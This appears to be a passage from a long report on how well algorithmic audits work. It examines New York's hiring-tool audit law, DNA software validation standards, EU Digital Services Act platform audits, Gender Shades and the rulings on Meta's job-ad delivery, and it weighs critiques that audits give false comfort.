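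Some employers did change their practices. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. An unused tool cannot discriminate, but dropping it helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are fairer. Auditors also told Groves that the law had prompted some companies to adopt broader AI safeguards that they might not otherwise have introduced.

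### Did it build an auditing profession?

The law was more successful at creating a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The law also gave auditors a common test to apply, which Groves counts among its achievements. An interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but is needed to make the others.

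A profession also needs agreed methods and a way to deal with bad work. Auditors had trouble even with the impact ratio, which the law defines. The calculation divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from a single firm, which had combined the data in a way that sometimes made a different group the standard of comparison. Auditors also told Groves that they struggled to get the data they needed and had no clear standards for their role.

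Some auditors and vendors claimed more than their audits could support. The law sets no standard for passing, so auditors could set their own. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit had used only test data.

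### Flaws of this law and flaws of audits

Legislators could correct many of these problems without changing how auditors work. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and would have the regulator keep all the reports, including old ones, in a public collection. If both changes became law, a regulator could ask a vendor for a list of its customers in the city and check which of them had registered an audit, and those that had not would usually be in breach.

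Requiring results for each employer and job would deal with much of the pooling problem. A ban on random scores would be even simpler.

Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio as a passing score, even if it is arbitrary and blunt, because employers currently take less risk by hiding a bad result than by publishing it. But a fixed threshold would give auditors a reason to regroup the data until a tool passed, and it would produce false alarms in small groups. The city's 2% rule avoids some of those false alarms but leaves people out. In the Cornell study, employers omitted a fifth of all impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

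Employers would also fear lawsuits under a better law, because a city cannot protect them from claims under federal law. Stronger enforcement could still make hiding an audit more expensive than publishing it.

Missing information about race and sex is a problem for bias audits everywhere, and it also limited the pymetrics study. A law can require auditors to report how uncertain their results are. It can also let applicants tell the auditor their race and sex without the recruiter seeing their answers, though some will still prefer not to answer.

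## Why can a system pass its audit and still do harm?

A system can pass its audit and still harm people in ways the auditor did not examine. Choosing favourable data can also make a result look better than it should, as when auditors pool hiring records from different employers, but some passes are misleading even when the data are sound.

Sometimes a company describes a narrow audit as a broad one. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the consultancy ORCAA had found that its hiring algorithms worked as advertised on fairness and bias. ORCAA had examined only one use, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Alex Engler, a researcher at Brookings, read the report and objected that the audit did not cover the most criticised products, such as those that analysed applicants' faces. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have thought the audit covered those products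 too.

### What DNA software tells a court

A more serious example comes from criminal trials. A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people, and US forensic laboratories increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software to work out whether a suspect is one of them. The software compares the mixture with the suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(E if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(E if the suspect did not)

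Here E is the DNA in the sample, and P is how probable that DNA would be under each explanation. For a mixture of three people, the software might compare "the suspect and two unknown people" with "three unknown people". A ratio of 10,000 means the DNA would be 10,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed than if he or she had not. A ratio below 1 means the DNA would be less probable if the suspect had contributed.

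The probability that the suspect contributed depends on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 100,000, a ratio of 10,000 raises them to 1 to 10.

The software's accuracy depends on how many people contributed to the sample, how much DNA it contains and how much came from each person. A laboratory that has tested the software only on mixtures of up to four people has little reason to trust its answer for a mixture of six. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories' own tests had established.

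Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, an audit standard that sets what these tests must cover. The standard and its factsheet describe the purpose of the tests as finding the range of DNA samples for which the software is reliable.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Angela Jin and colleagues compared the standard with five published audits of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. The audits came from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. When the researchers read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed, all five audits complied. But none of them specified which kinds of DNA sample the laboratory should not analyse with the software.

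Only the Maryland audit claimed to follow ASB 018, and three of the others were finished before the standard existed. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, not that laboratories did less because of it. But if audits from before 2020 already complied, the standard did not require those laboratories to improve.

### Testing the software without its users

Before STRmix can calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably.

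The Palm Beach and Maryland auditors knew how many people had contributed to each DNA mixture and gave the software that number. In a real case, nobody knows it. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures. For several of those 25, the software's results wrongly suggested that someone who had contributed had not. An audit that supplies the right number will miss these errors, although they would affect a defendant just as much as a fault in the code.

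The New York auditors also argued that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results, correct the settings and run the software again. They may be right, but they did not test whether analysts noticed. According to a memo at the front of the Colorado report, ESR, which developed STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ESR's staff may therefore have made whatever human judgements the audit involved, and they do not work under the same conditions as the laboratory's analysts.

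### What "consider" and "address" allow

The wording of ASB 018 lets a laboratory do very little and still comply.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What could satisfy it | What its purpose required |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of people | Noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls | Measuring how often the software then gives a wrong answer |
| "Address" precision, meaning how much results vary between runs | Testing one four-person mixture, as Maryland did | Testing every kind of sample the laboratory analyses |
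| Perform "sufficient" studies | Any number of samples, without a reason | A minimum number, or a reason for the number chosen |
| Determine the system's "limitations", a word used only in a definition | Advising analysts to be cautious, as Colorado did | Naming the samples that the laboratory will not analyse |

The standard also separates requirements that make sense only together. One requires laboratories to address accuracy, and another requires them to evaluate the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can satisfy both without ever measuring how the analyst's inputs affect accuracy.

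Laboratories also do not have to decide in advance what counts as failure. Maryland found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of other people, and reported that it had performed "as expected". Its report does not state what error rate would have been too high. An earlier New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

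One of New York's reports treats likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This prevents weak results from misleading a jury, but the software can still produce a very high ratio for an innocent person who shares much of a real contributor's DNA profile, most obviously a relative. Colorado and Maryland tested mixtures of relatives' DNA, but the other three audits do not appear to have deliberately included them.

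Vague wording has a legitimate purpose, because laboratories have different equipment and cases. But a standard could let each laboratory choose its own limits and still require it to write them down.

### How judges treat compliance

Before expert evidence reaches a jury in a US federal court, the judge may hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough. One factor is whether there are standards controlling how experts use the technique. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that a DNA program complied with the relevant standards, including one from the board that publishes ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

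That reasoning is unsound because a laboratory can comply with the standard without finding the software's limits. Laboratories therefore have an incentive not to set clear limits. A laboratory that sets them gives defence lawyers a reason to challenge results outside them, as happened in *Ortiz*, while one that sets none can still tell the judge that it met the standard. A weak standard can thus contribute to audit washing even when nobody intends to deceive.

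The study has limits. Two of its five authors are DNA experts who often testify in cases involving such software, and an official inspector might read the standard more strictly than they did. The five audits cover a small share of the 91 US laboratories that use STRmix. The study also does not show that the software gave a wrong result in any particular trial.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

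The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that under Article 37 an auditor must check whether a platform meets all its duties in the Act's main chapter and follows any voluntary codes it has joined. The duties cover content moderation, recommendations, advertising, the protection of children and risks to society, such as harm to elections.

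The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it other services in the previous 12 months. The auditor also cannot accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York.

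Few platforms get a clean report overall. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every audit in the first round, published in late 2024, except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. But auditors give a separate opinion on each duty, and most of these opinions are positive. The share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026).

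Some of these passes mean little because the platform defined the terms it was audited against. The Act uses words such as "promptly" and "frequently" without defining them, and EY's contract to audit Facebook excluded legal interpretation. Holznagel (2025) found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's report repeated the wording of the law and then added Facebook's own definition where there was one. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year.

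The Act also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to anyone they know with "reasonable certainty" to be a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* reports that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram interpreted this standard as referring to the age users had stated. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult, and the platform could pass the audit without trying to find out the user's real age.

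Albert found that, for risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented procedure for assessing them. A platform can follow its procedure carefully and still underestimate a risk. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that there is still no established method for assessing these risks.

### Access that auditors lack or do not use

Auditors often cannot see the code or data they need, as with the leased hiring tools in New York. The Digital Services Act should have solved this problem for platforms, because it entitles auditors to see all relevant data and enter the company's premises.

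Zornetta found that the auditors of the large platforms relied heavily on the companies' own documents and processes. EY wrote in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms can be biased or behave in unintended ways. Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. He objects that these dangers are a reason to examine the algorithms. That is hard to dispute, since recommendation algorithms decide much of what people see on YouTube.

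EY and KPMG also gave no opinion on many of the duties that the European Commission was already investigating because, they argued, the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert thinks they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits these gaps. He also notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the reason.

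In its audit of X, FTI gave opinions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks related to its use of data, but never provided the assessment.

Yet FTI passed X on its duty to let researchers use its public data, after reviewing the company's internal processes. In December 2025 the Commission found that X had breached this duty, one of three breaches for which it fined the company. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer get the data independently and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles. FTI might have discovered the problem by asking researchers who had applied.

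The Commission's decision also shows that passing an audit does not necessarily protect a company. X cited its audit's conclusions to defend its public archive of advertisements, and the European Commission (2026) considered that argument separately before finding a breach. The Commission has its own investigators and can reject an auditor's opinion, whereas a judge at a hearing on DNA evidence depends on what the two sides present.

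### When the system changes

An audit describes a system during a particular period. For example, when the Palm Beach laboratory audited version 2.6.2 of STRmix, it did not measure that version's precision and relied partly on its earlier tests of version 2.4.

Platforms change far more often. Their recommendation systems keep learning from new data, and engineers regularly alter them and run experiments on users. TikTok lets users change how it recommends videos. KPMG, which had to audit these options, reported that it could not tell whether they had worked throughout the audit period, because it did not have evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that the options worked.

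*Beyond the Checkbox* compares these reports with those on Facebook and Instagram, and finds that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached less favourable conclusions than those who made confident claims with little support. A reader who compared only the conclusions could therefore think a platform was worse when its auditor was just more candid.

### When nobody else can check the result

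Other experts could catch some of these mistakes if auditors published enough detail. The DNA reports often describe their test samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA and in other ways. According to one New York report, people who had not contributed to a mixture received very low likelihood ratios, or zero, but the report's charts show several false positives without listing their exact values. With those values and a description of each sample, a defence expert could work out how often the software had been wrong about samples like the one in her client's case.

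Most laboratories do not release even this much. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports exist, but they found only these five in the main public collection.

Platforms must publish their audit reports but can remove confidential information, and Albert writes that it is hard to tell what evidence the auditors used. The Act also requires platforms to give people a way to label posts as advertisements. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on this duty for eight platforms popular with influencers. All eight passed, even though their auditors understood the duty differently and some checked it much less rigorously than others.

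### What a direct test of TikTok found

Outsiders can sometimes avoid this problem by testing the platform themselves with automated accounts, as *Beyond the Checkbox* recommends. That study did not run such a test, but some of the same researchers did in December 2025. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether TikTok obeyed the ban on profiled advertising to minors.

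The researchers created pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, and used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days. Each account watched to the end, liked and saved any video that matched its interest, and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a pair interested in politics because its videos were too hard to classify, which left beauty, fitness and gaming.

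The six remaining accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. In a sample of 113 videos, its classifications matched the researchers' about 90% of the time. The table separates advertisements that TikTok was paid to show from "creator ads", in which influencers or brands promoted something without paying TikTok.

| Minor's interest | Paid ads matching the interest | Creator ads matching the interest |
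|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) |
| Fitness | None shown | 40 of 45 (89%) |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) |

To estimate the effect of profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracted the share of ads on that topic shown to other accounts of the same age. Beauty ads made up 92% of the creator ads shown to the minor's beauty account and about 6% of those shown to the other two minors, so the effect was 86 percentage points. Across all three minors, it was between 84 and 93 points. For paid ads shown to adults, whom platforms may lawfully profile, it was 10 to 16 points.

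TikTok therefore appeared to obey the ban. The Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, so the ban does not cover creator ads. TikTok also provides the labels the Act requires, but creators used them on only 14 of the 237 creator ads the minors saw. An auditor could correctly pass TikTok on both duties while teenagers kept seeing unlabelled advertising matched to their interests.

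The test does not show that TikTok singles out children for this advertising. Creator ads also matched the adults' interests closely, and an account that likes every beauty video will get more of them, including commercial ones. The researchers used only three pairs of accounts in one country and did not measure whether the advertising harmed anyone. But the test recorded what the platform showed its users, which an auditor could not have learned from TikTok's policies.

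### Would better standards and access solve the problem?

People who favour audits can reply that these are the faults of a young profession, and for ASB 018 they are largely right. Without any scientific advance, a revised standard could require laboratories to list the kinds of sample they plan to analyse, set acceptable error rates in advance, and test each kind using their own analysts' estimates. It could also require them to publish the results for each kind and state the resulting limits. Jin and colleagues recommend involving defence lawyers and independent scientists in writing such standards, because laboratories have an interest in keeping the wording flexible.

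The Commission could likewise tell platform auditors to examine duties that it is investigating. Holznagel also wants auditors to say what they think the law requires, even though they will sometimes disagree. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues suggest in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) that auditors sample posts and check them against the law and the platform's rules. This would show what the platform's moderators miss, which an auditor cannot learn by reading their instructions.

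Better access would help when a company withholds documents, as X did. It would help less when auditors already have a right to the data but give no opinion on the algorithms, so a right of access needs to come with a duty to test them.

Standards can only partly address changes to a system. A laboratory can repeat its tests for each new version of its DNA software. A platform changes too often for that, so auditors would have to keep test accounts running all year. *Beyond the Checkbox* acknowledges that such accounts behave more simply than real people and that other researchers often cannot reproduce the results.

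Some harm would continue even if audits were perfect. If the law does not count influencer marketing as advertising, a more thorough audit will only confirm more reliably that TikTok complies, so legislators would have to change the definition. Similarly, the hospital algorithm predicted cost accurately, but its designers had chosen the wrong target. Testing also cannot determine how many false positives a criminal court should accept. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may disagree about whether Maryland's 1.3% is low enough.

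Better standards would still let platforms choose their own auditors. After FTI's critical report, X hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions on many matters under investigation, and Albert reports that BDO did so in X's audit. The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and X may have had reasons other than the report for switching. A stricter standard could have required BDO to give an opinion, but X would still have been free to replace an auditor whose opinions it disliked.

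## Do audits change the systems they examine?

After an audit, an organisation may repair or withdraw the system, a regulator or court may impose a penalty, and legislators may write a new rule. None of these effects guarantees that the system will harm fewer people, which is what those affected mostly want. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, or repair a fault that was doing little damage.

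It is hard to tell whether an audit caused a change. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that Twitter stopped using its image-cropping tool for most image previews after outside researchers and its own team confirmed what users had said about it. The users, the researchers or the company's team could have prompted the decision, or Twitter might just have wanted to end the bad publicity. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces after ORCAA's audit, but Birhane and colleagues point out that it announced changes only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

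Famous successes make audits look more effective than they are. Suppose auditors examine 100 systems and 20 of the owners make repairs. If journalists report 15 of the repairs but only 5 of the 80 cases without one, readers will think audits succeed 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Unpublished audits can have the opposite effect, because outsiders don't hear about the faults they helped to repair.

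### Which audits led to change?

Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to compare the effects of different auditors. They reviewed academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and the work of selected organisations outside academia. Their definition of an effect was generous and included media coverage of a harm that people had overlooked.

| Auditors | Usual effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear; occasionally a repair | The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image software, withdrew it |
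| Journalists | Repairs, lawsuits and action by regulators | The US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements |
| Campaign groups | Court victories, moratoriums and abolition | The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho |
| Government bodies | Fines and new standards | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
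| Lawyers acting for affected people | Reversal or withdrawal of a system | The UK government abandoned an algorithm for grading school-leavers |
| Lawyers acting for companies | Mostly confidential | None that outsiders can confirm |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear | ORCAA's work indirectly influenced White House policy |

They concluded that journalists' audits had the greatest effect. But they compared all the academic papers they could find with the work of ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, and a typical academic paper will look weak beside a famous investigation. The academic sample also came from conferences, mostly in computing, and left out journals such as *Science*, which published the hospital algorithm audit that led the algorithm's developer to test a repair.

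Some of these changes also had other causes. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used a grading algorithm that set off student protests as well as a legal challenge, and the government gave in within days.

In the review, audits were more likely to lead to change when the auditors named a particular product and said what they wanted its owner to do. It also helped if they took their findings to people with the power to act, and worked with or for the people the system had harmed. These choices seemed to matter more than the method of measurement, whether the audit came before or after launch, or whether the auditor worked inside the company. Academic auditors rarely demanded anything specific, because they mostly wanted to publish a paper. ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general for critics to base a precise demand on.

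This pattern comes from selected cases, so it does not prove that specific demands cause change. Campaigners may make their most specific demands of companies that are already under pressure and likely to give in. But the advice takes little effort to follow, and it is plausible because a company can more easily ignore a finding about "facial analysis" in general than one about its own product.

### Gender Shades and the companies it did not name

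The follow-up to Gender Shades allows a better comparison, because it included companies that the first audit had not named. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They measured how often each product got a person's gender wrong in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They published the results in February 2018. That August, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated products on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results.

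| Product | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies' products improved, most of all on the group for which the first audit had found the highest error rates. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men, so some accounts overstate its improvement when they say that the follow-up found no significant gaps in the three companies' products.

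The named companies might have improved without the audit, because the technology was advancing quickly. The results for Amazon and Kairos make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In 2018 their error rates on darker-skinned women were about as high as the named companies' had been a year earlier, so the industry as a whole had evidently not solved the problem. However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also had not chosen the companies at random, and Microsoft, for example, may have been better able than Kairos to fix its product quickly.

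Another possibility is that the companies tuned their products to the test, since they knew what kind of photograph the auditors used. *Saving Face* (2020) provides some evidence against this. It used photographs of celebrities instead and again found smaller disparities in the products of companies that had already been audited. By then these companies included Amazon, which had disputed the 2019 results but later released an updated product.

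The same researchers found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest disparities in classifying gender, the task that auditors had publicly tested, and larger ones in other tasks. The researchers suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measured. If so, an auditor who picks one task to make the findings specific, as Birhane and colleagues recommend, may prompt fixes to that task alone.

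Two of the companies later gave up the function. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's gender and age. Amazon stopped letting the police use its facial recognition in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely. The audits had helped make these products controversial, but IBM and Amazon acted within weeks of the police murder of George Floyd, when protesters across the United States were pressing companies to stop supplying the police.

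### From a test of Facebook to two rulings

It can take years to get from an outside audit to a legal finding, as campaigners against bias in Facebook's job advertisements discovered. Advertisers on Facebook can say whom they want to reach, but Facebook's algorithm decides which of those people see the advertisement. The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads?* (2020) describes a 2019 settlement with US civil rights groups that addressed how advertisers choose their audiences. Facebook agreed to make them declare when they were advertising jobs, housing or credit, so that it could restrict those choices. The settlement did not address the algorithm's choices, and researchers continued to find skewed audiences.

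David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, explained to The Markup how this can happen without anyone intending it. The algorithm learns from what people have done before, which partly reflects past discrimination. It treats the resulting pattern as a preference and applies it to the next person with a similar profile.

The skew might also have a lawful explanation, if more men than women were qualified for a job. Researchers at the University of Southern California accounted for this by comparing advertisements for jobs that require much the same qualifications. DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2021) reports that Facebook showed an advertisement for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, to a mostly male audience. It showed one for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women, to more women. The algorithm therefore appeared to be reproducing the gender balance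 of the existing workforces.

The campaign group Global Witness then paid Facebook to show advertisements for real jobs in six countries, including the Netherlands and France, and recorded who saw them. Across these countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs that men typically do, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs that women typically do, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. In France, women made up 94% of the people who saw an advertisement for a childcare job, and men made up 85% of those who saw one for a pilot.

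Global Witness also complained to two UK regulators. Facebook told the group that its system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in". That may be accurate, but it is a weak defence, because European law prohibits indirect discrimination (the European equivalent of disparate impact), which a company can commit without intending to.

In 2023 Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. The institute ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, on 18 February 2025. The complainants' law firm sets out the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*:

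1. Showing people job advertisements is a service, so equality law applies to it.
2. Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta then had to rebut the presumption, and failed to.
4. Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it finds, and it had not shown that it was doing so.

The second and third steps could help other outside auditors, because Global Witness did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. Once it had shown a large enough disparity, Meta, which had the data, had to provide the explanation.

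France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 after complaints from two women's organisations working with Global Witness. It found that both sexes lose opportunities, and women may lose more if the jobs they do not see are better paid. It gave Meta three months to report how it would make job advertising non-discriminatory. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*).

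Neither ruling is binding. If an organisation ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a certain date and, if that fails, publish a report that names it, but cannot fine it. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), published about three months after Meta's deadline, describes the case without naming the company and mentions no change to the algorithm. It does record compliance in other cases, such as a university that dropped an unlawful income requirement for a teaching post. Global Witness's audit has led to two legal findings against Meta, but Meta is not known to have fixed the problem.

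Meta did change its algorithm in the United States, where the Justice Department had sued it over housing advertisements. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta stopped using the audience-selection tool and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw these advertisements. The consultancy Guidehouse checked its compliance. The evidence of bias was largely similar to that in Europe, but the Justice Department could take Meta to court. Private groups can sometimes sue too. In Washington, D.C., the Equal Rights Center is suing Meta over discrimination in how it delivers advertisements, and a judge has refused to dismiss the case, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

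### The UK regulator's audits of recruitment tools

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine companies, but it audited recruitment software by agreement. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it examined several companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. It excluded tools that process biometric data or use generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*.

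The auditors found problems that applicants would have been unlikely to notice. Some tools guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics (BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024)). They also found that some companies did not test their tools' accuracy properly, or collected personal data they did not need.

The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. They wanted companies to process personal information fairly, collect as little of it as possible, and tell candidates clearly how the tool would use it. The ICO (2024) announced that the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation.

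This is a much better response than Global Witness got from Meta. The ICO's auditors had the companies' cooperation, could recommend a specific change for each fault, and worked for a body that could later investigate. But companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing than most to make changes. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and a company that partially accepts one may leave out the most expensive part. The acceptance figures do not show how many faults the companies fixed, or whether any applicant got a fairer assessment as a result.

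The ICO returned to the subject on 31 March 2026 with *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how employers use automation. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers (DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026)) and concluded that many employers were probably letting software make decisions about applicants with no meaningful human involvement, often without realising it. These employers therefore lacked safeguards that the law requires, such as monitoring for bias and telling applicants about their rights.

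This finding points to a limit on what the earlier audits could achieve. Even if a vendor carries out every recommendation and sells a tool meant to assist recruiters, an employer can still reject everyone with a low score without looking at their applications. The ICO published draft guidance with the report, and DLA Piper expects that the ICO may take enforcement action against employers who fall short.

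### Were fewer people harmed?

Most of this evidence concerns systems, not the people they affect. Raji and Buolamwini measured errors on photographs, not the consequences for people the software misclassified. Optum's experiment with its hospital algorithm greatly reduced the measured bias but did not show that more Black patients received care. New York's published audits are too incomplete to show whether hiring became fairer.

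One of the few studies to go further, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Basileal Imana and colleagues, 2025), tested the system that Meta built under its US settlement by buying real advertisements and comparing the results with and without it. The system reduced the disparities between groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

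Suppose a landlord's advertisement reaches 600 white people and 400 Black people, and after a change to the algorithm the same budget reaches 400 of each. The disparity has disappeared, but only because 200 fewer white people have seen the advertisement. No more Black people have seen it. The researchers noted that the settlement allowed this kind of levelling down. The settlement also measured how many times Facebook displayed an advertisement, not how many different people saw it. The researchers tested another method that reduced disparities while reaching more people in every group, so the higher cost was avoidable.

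A reviewer who checked only whether Meta had met the settlement's targets would have missed this problem, because the targets measured equality between groups and not whether people looking for a home saw the advertisements.

The randomised experiment in Gujarat remains the strongest evidence that better audits can reduce harm. A regulator could test software audits in a similar way. The ICO cannot audit every recruitment company at once, so it could draw lots to decide which to audit first. A year later, it could collect applicants' results from all the companies and check whether people had fared better with the audited tools than with those not yet audited.

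## When is restricting or abandoning a system better than auditing it?

Some people who object to an automated system would still object to an improved version. An auditor usually takes the system's purpose as given and checks how well it works. Critics of auditing say such audits can delay or replace a decision about whether to use the system at all.

### Comfort in place of control

Long before algorithmic audits were common, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver. British governments had handed work to separate agencies and wanted a new way to control them, so they audited outputs such as exam results and the number of patients treated. In The Independent's account of his thesis, audits offer a "comforting illusion" that people can understand and manage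 things that may be beyond their control.

Power also argued that audits change the organisations they examine, because managers start to produce whatever figures auditors can check. Value-for-money audits, for example, were supposed to show whether policies worked. According to a summary of Power's research written for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, auditors tended to look at costs and measurable outputs instead.

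New York's bias audits fit this description, since an impact ratio is easy to calculate but does not show whether a hiring tool picks good workers. The Gujarat experiment partly supports Power, because auditors whom the factories chose and paid gave the regulator false comfort. It also counts against him, because the reports became more accurate once the researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid. The false comfort therefore came largely from the auditors' incentives, which a government can change.

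### The case for firm rules

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, applied a similar criticism to AI in 2023. It distinguishes procedural rules, which require a company to document, test or disclose something, from "bright-line" rules, which forbid certain conduct. A company can treat an audit as a routine expense and keep its business model unchanged. AI Now argues that audits entrench the industry's power in this way, and that they draw politicians and campaigners away from stronger remedies.

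Part of AI Now's evidence is that technology companies have welcomed this approach. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have published their own tools for assessing AI. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called it "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and supported voluntary frameworks. AI Now also objects that proposals to involve affected communities in audits, or to give researchers access to data, leave the hardest work to the people with the least money.

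Some systems may also be too large to audit usefully. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

The industry's preference for voluntary frameworks does not prove that audits displace firmer rules. In September 2026, California adopted both rules for AI auditors (SB 813) and limits on how employers may use software to dismiss people (SB 947). The same state senator, Jerry McNerney, wrote both bills. Industry groups also opposed the auditing laws, which they would have had little reason to do if audits only helped them. AI Now's argument is more convincing when it says that audits take up effort that could go to firmer rules. New York's consumer department received no new resources to enforce the city's audit law, and the council could have spent the same political effort on a simpler rule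 that cost less to enforce.

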